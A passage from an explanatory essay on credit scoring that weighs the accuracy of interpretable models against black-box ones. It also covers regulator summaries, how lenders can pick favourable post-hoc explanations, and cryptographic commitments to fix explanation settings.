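The main reply is that a complex model may be accurate enough to justify the extra difficulty. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would allow an exception on this basis. Another is that many lenders already use a black-box model, and a replacement costs money, may decline different people and has no record of performance. Rudin accepts that interpretable models can take more computation and expertise to build, and that many organisations lack analysts with the necessary training, but considers the effort worthwhile when mistakes have serious consequences. Already having a model in use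 is a better reason to explain and monitor it during a transition than to keep it permanently.

### How large the accuracy gap is in credit

The best-known evidence for complex models is a 2015 benchmark by Lessmann and colleagues, which compared 41 classifiers on several credit data sets. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* reports that ensembles consistently gained 3 to 5 AUC points in that benchmark. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* cites a 2021 study in which boosted trees and random forests also beat the other models.

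Some comparisons mix the effect of a complex model with the effect of more inputs. In the FinRegLab study, the boosted model beat the logistic regression by about 5 AUC points, but it also had about 15 times as many inputs. A neural network with the same inputs as the regression did worse than the regression.

The choice of interpretable model also affects predictive performance. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared six methods on 40 data sets that were not specific to credit. One was the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which adds up a separate curve for each input and a surface for selected pairs of inputs, so a person can plot every part of it. Its average AUC was 0.919, compared with 0.917 for the two boosted-tree methods. The two versions of the paper's own more compact model scored 0.911 and 0.905. On the 24 real data sets,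 one of the boosted-tree methods scored 0.909 and the EBM scored 0.908.

A model that a person can plot may still be hard to check. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) argues that the surfaces in models such as EBMs are often too irregular to compare with expert knowledge. Koike restricts each surface to a simple shape based on a bell curve. On six benchmarks, this model was about as accurate as standard models that add up one curve per input, and nearly as accurate as those that also include pairs of inputs.

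Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, measured what a model loses as it becomes easier to read. They began with an equation that multiplies inputs together, each raised to a power learned from the data:

z = α · x₁^β₁ · x₂^β₂ · … · xₘ^βₘ

The predicted probability of default or fraud is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This equation was simplified in several ways. Pruning keeps only the inputs with the largest powers, positive or negative. A directional rule also reduces each power to its sign, giving statements such as "predict default when the last payment is low". A scorecard turns each remaining input into a yes-or-no condition worth one to five points, and a tally gives every condition one point.

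The table shows the area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how well a model picks out rare bad cases. A random ranking would score about the same as the share of bad cases.

| Data | Share of bad cases | Full equation | Pruned | Directional rule | Scorecard | Tally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan default | 0.101 | 0.886 | 0.885 | 0.642 | 0.329 | 0.300 |
| Credit default | 0.221 | 0.380 | 0.377 | 0.381 | 0.303 | 0.334 |
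| Account fraud | 0.094 | 0.647 | 0.647 | 0.639 | 0.333 | 0.291 |
| Card fraud | 0.002 | 0.677 | 0.675 | 0.621 | 0.018 | 0.017 |

Pruning barely reduced performance, even when it cut the loan equation from 42 inputs to about seven. Scorecards and tallies performed much worse. Conventional scorecards may do better, because they can use several bands for each input, while Lumadjeng and colleagues split most inputs at the median and did not look for better thresholds.

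The loan results are also of little use for deciding on new applications, because the inputs include interest received and the time since the last payment, which a lender knows only after making the loan. The study compared the equation with simplified versions of itself, not with boosted trees, so it does not measure the gap between interpretable and black-box models.

Two equally accurate models can make different decisions. On the credit default data, the directional rule was as accurate as the full equation, but Kendall's τ between their scores was 0.74. If ties are rare, the two models ranked about 13% of pairs of customers in opposite order. A lender that switched to an equally accurate rule could therefore refuse different people.

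Lumadjeng and colleagues can predict this change before testing the directional rule:

τ = (2/π) · arcsin(ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the logarithms of the two scores, calculated from the learned powers and the training data. On three of the data sets, the prediction was wrong by 0.017 on average. On the account fraud data, where many cases had tied scores, the average error was 0.236.

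Readers also differed over which format they would use. Fourteen respondents who worked in finance or risk chose the directional rule in 57% of assessments and a scorecard or tally in 29%. Among 20 AI researchers, the shares were 18% and 72%. The samples are small, but the results suggest that a lender should test a format on the people who will use it.

Vidal and Ferry conclude that because many models perform almost equally well, accuracy alone cannot justify the choice between them, and a lender can often pick a more transparent model with little loss of accuracy. For a validator, a gap of a few thousandths in AUC is a weak reason to accept a black-box model, though a gap of several points, measured with the same inputs, would be a stronger one.

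### A regulator's alternative to a ban

*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) argues that regulators can lose more by banning complex models than by overseeing them imperfectly. In its analysis, the regulator sees only a summary of the lender's model, a linear regression that predicts the model's scores from a few inputs. The regulator can require the lender to choose a model whose summary has particular coefficients.

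They tested this on about 300,000 US credit card files with 518 inputs, using summaries of five inputs each. A general summary used the inputs that best predicted repayment. A targeted summary used those that best predicted whether a person belonged to a racial or ethnic minority, because the regulator wanted to reduce differences between groups.

| Lender's model | Approval gap between groups | Mean squared error |
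|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, no constraint | 4.5 points | 0.093 |
| Linear model with five inputs | 1.8 points | 0.110 |
| Boosted trees, general summary constrained | 0.9 points | 0.103 |
| Boosted trees, targeted summary constrained | Less than 0.1 points | 0.103 |

Both constrained models had a smaller approval gap and a lower error than the simple model. The targeted summary worked best, although its inputs were not the ones that best described the model's overall behaviour. A validator can likewise choose what to summarise based on the question.

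The result is weaker as a reply to Rudin, because a linear model with five inputs represents interpretable models poorly. In a second test, the regulator wanted accurate scores in a recession. Compared with the simple model, the targeted constraint reduced the error in bad conditions from 0.196 to 0.156 but raised it in good conditions from 0.104 to 0.125.

### What a supervisor can accept as evidence

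The regulator in that analysis chose the summary. A supervisor has less reason to rely on an explanation supplied by the lender. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) considers cases in which the lender and the examiner have opposing interests. A lender accused of discrimination wants an explanation that nobody can contest. It can choose the explanation method, the settings, the reference data and, because many models are equally accurate, even the model. Each choice may be reasonable, and the examiner has no uniquely correct explanation to compare with the result.

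Researchers found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person in the German Credit data. For a typical person, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a boosted model also worked for a logistic regression. The four-factor lender can likewise choose among explanations by changing LIME's kernel width. Explanations can also be designed to mislead.

Bordt and colleagues add that an examiner has to query the model even to check that an explanation relates to it. With that access, the examiner could ignore the explanation and test the decisions directly, for example by comparing refusal rates between groups on an independent set of applicants. This would reveal the difference between groups A and B that the one-rule surrogate in an earlier example did not show.

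But a model with hundreds of inputs allows far too many queries for an examiner to try them all. Extracted rules can suggest which ones to try. Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner's tests might resemble explanation methods, and say the important thing is that the examiner designs and runs them. A supervisor with query access could therefore extract its own rules from the lender's model and check anything suspicious with further queries.

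They limit their criticism to situations with opposing interests and consider explanations useful for finding faults during development. A bank's validator falls between these two cases. The bank benefits from finding faults, but developers may want approval for a model they have spent months building, so the validator should run the explanations independently.

Even with full access to the code and training data, a supervisor could not determine which explanation was correct, and few supervisors would have the resources to rebuild every model. Bordt and colleagues conclude that regulators who want to leave firms no discretion would have to ban black-box models. They expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research testing this in adversarial settings.

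Fixing the explanation method in advance also limits the lender's freedom. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) propose a cryptographic system for doing so in *ExpProof*. The lender first publishes a commitment, a code that ties it to one model and one set of LIME settings. With each explanation, it sends a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the applicant check that the explanation came from that model and those settings. Neither the commitment nor the proof reveals the model's parameters. In tests on three standard data sets, a proof for a neural network took at most 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check.

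The proof shows that the lender followed the procedure, but not that the procedure gives the right reasons. A lender could commit to whichever LIME width gave the reasons it preferred and pass every check. To remove that choice, a supervisor would have to set the width or require a justification before the lender made any decisions.

Supervisors may soon have more tools of their own. *Project Noor* is developing a prototype that would let them check the transparency, fairness and robustness of financial firms' AI models. The BIS Innovation Hub's Hong Kong Centre leads the project, with the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority as partners. It was still under way in August 2025. The project is meant to help supervisors form their own opinions, not to set definitive standards, and firms remain responsible for explaining their models.

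What supervisors choose to test could have a large effect on lenders. Black and colleagues' interviewees said regulators' examinations influenced their fair lending work more than the threat of lawsuits did. One engineer said firms tested credit models mainly for differences by race and sex, and had little interest in other legally protected characteristics, because regulators seemed satisfied.
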